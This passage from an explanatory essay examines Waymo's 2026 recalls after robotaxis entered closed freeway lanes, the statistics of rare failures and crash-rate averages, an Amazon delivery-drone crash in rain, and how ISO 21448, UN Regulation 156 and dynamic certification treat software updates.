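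One could reply that "closed freeway lane" covers many different situations. The spring entries involved ramp signs and cones in a neighbouring lane, while the autumn ones also involved patrol cars and construction vehicles. If each arrangement needs its own correction, lane closures have their own heavy tail of rare cases, but if one good correction would cover them all, the June software was inadequate. We can't tell which is true from the public record, because it doesn't show how the June software performed on the closures where it later failed.

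The Good–Turing estimate has the same difficulty, because it depends on which failures are counted as the same kind. The two freeway recalls list 24 entries, 13 in spring and 11 in autumn. The estimate is 0% if all 24 count as one kind, and 100% if each exact arrangement of signs and cones counts as its own kind. Engineers could reasonably treat two failures as the same kind if one correction fixes both, but they can apply that rule only after making the correction.

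The entries weren't independent either. Five of the spring entries happened in Phoenix on one day, and seven in the Bay Area on another. When a crew closes a lane on a busy route, one car after another meets the same cones, so seven entries may contain little more information than one. This is a disadvantage of a fleet with identical software, because human drivers differ and a confusing closure usually misleads only some of them.

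Even determining whether the June update lowered the entry rate would require the number of freeway miles driven under each software version and a record of every closure the cars handled correctly. The autumn count starts on October 1, and the number of freeway trips may have been quite different by then.

Waymo's clearest failure was its decision to resume freeway driving. It had quickly restricted its cars after the flood and after both groups of spring entries, consistent with Koopman's advice to fix a problem when it first appears, before it makes the news. But it returned to freeways about five weeks after the Bay Area entries, and whatever evidence it had that the new software was ready turned out to be insufficient.

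### Low crash rates and recurring surprises

Waymo called the November filings "standard steps" in refining its technology. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes the company's statement, which describes the recalls as voluntary. Waymo also pointed out that the 11 autumn entries caused no collision or injury, and it says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

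That figure is compatible with everything in the recalls, because a crash rate is an average over all miles. It adds up each kind of situation i according to how often it occurs and how likely it is to end in a crash:

crash rate = Σ (frequencyᵢ × probability of a crashᵢ)

Speeding, drunkenness and inattention cause many human crashes, and a robotaxi can avoid most of those while still handling roadworks badly. If human drivers had 200 serious crashes per billion miles and robotaxis had 10, robotaxis would have 95% fewer. Suppose robotaxis also wrongly entered closed lanes 1,000 times per billion miles. If one entry in 1,000 ended in a serious crash, their total would rise from 10 to 11, still about 94% fewer than human drivers. If one in ten did, the total would rise to 110, or 45% fewer.

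So the average depends on how dangerous each entry is, and 11 harmless entries provide little evidence about that. If each entry carried a 24% chance of a collision, 11 entries in a row would still be collision-free about 5% of the time. This calculation treats the entries as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

An average over passengers' miles also doesn't show who bears the risk. A road worker behind a line of cones gains little from a robotaxi's good record at ordinary junctions. A regulator therefore has good reason to act on one kind of failure, even while accepting that the service as a whole is safer than human driving.

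Crash statistics miss some kinds of harm. During the San Francisco power cut, one stopped robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation. The mayor's office now thinks the cars work well in ordinary conditions and badly in unusual ones. Crash statistics can't refute that, because unusual conditions make up so few of the miles.

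### Two delivery drones in the rain

In a similar case in aviation, a software update made light rain hazardous to delivery drones. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed within minutes of each other at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon, and the NTSB investigated. The drones used lidar to measure their height, and the sensors gave false readings in the rain. As a result, the flight software registered each drone as having landed and cut power to its motors while it was about 200 feet above the ground.

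A recent update had made the lidar readings more vulnerable to rain. An earlier Amazon drone had switches that closed when its legs touched the ground, but the MK30 had none. With such a switch, the software could have required two independent signs of a landing. If rain produces a false lidar reading on one flight in 1,000 and a switch fails on one in 10,000, both go wrong on one flight in 10 million, as long as the rain doesn't affect the switch. Amazon disputed that the old switches would have prevented the crashes.

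The company paused its deliveries in January 2025 and resumed them about two months later with changed software. Its engineers were already testing the drone in rain, but they had missed the combination of rain, the new sensor settings and a rule that stopped the motors based on those sensors' readings. Waymo's school-bus fault was similar, because a change elsewhere in the software made an old feature dangerous.

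### What the rules require after release

ISO 21448 requires developers to show before release that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios "meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence" (quoted by Reichenbächer and colleagues). After release, they must monitor vehicles in the field, assess any new hazard and correct it if the risk is unreasonable. On-board data recorders can provide the evidence, and highly automated vehicles may need them, according to the standard.

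*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) supports the monitoring but questions the confidence. If the tail is heavy, a developer may be unable to afford enough driving to find the unknown hazards, even if all the evidence about known ones looks good. In fleet B, for example, a developer who had fixed 2,000 surprises would have an impressive record of corrections, but the risk would be almost as high as it was originally.

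In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves driving software before its release. NHTSA acts mainly on defects, so it often receives a recall report when the new software is already running, as it did with the school buses. California has more power through its permits, and its DMV could stop the freeway service without first proving which line of code was at fault.

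Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations approve each type of vehicle before sale. UN Regulation No. 156 extends this process to later software updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer has to assess whether it affects any approved system. If the existing approval no longer covers the updated vehicle, the authority has to extend that approval. The regulation defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, including changes to its settings.

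This definition is a poor fit for a planner that learns during the drive. Centaur, for instance, adjusts its parameters at the scene, so there is no package to assess and no numbered version to approve. The regulation does not ban such learning, but a manufacturer would struggle to show that every state the planner could reach still matches the approved type. The authority could approve strict limits on the learning, or the manufacturer could release what the cars have learned as an ordinary update.

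Dynamic certification is a proposal for approving systems whose safety nobody can fully establish in advance. A regulator first permits limited uses under limited conditions, then expands the permit as evidence accumulates and restricts it when a surprise shows that an assumption was wrong. Waymo's freeway service followed a similar pattern in 2026, opening and closing several times, but until November the company largely made those decisions itself.

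A formal version would set the conditions for reopening beforehand. The DMV might require 95% confidence that cars wrongly enter closed lanes less than once per million freeway miles. By the formula for a clean test record, that takes about 3 million miles without a wrongful entry. The miles would have to include plenty of roadworks, some of them at night, because driving on an open freeway doesn't test how a car responds to cones.

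Frequent updates make such a condition hard to meet. If Waymo released new software after every million miles, no version would complete the required 3 million unless the regulator accepted evidence from earlier versions. The regulator could reasonably accept that evidence for a change to the passenger display. It would need a good argument to accept it for any change to the planner, because in the school-bus fault a change to prediction altered how cars behaved at a stop arm.
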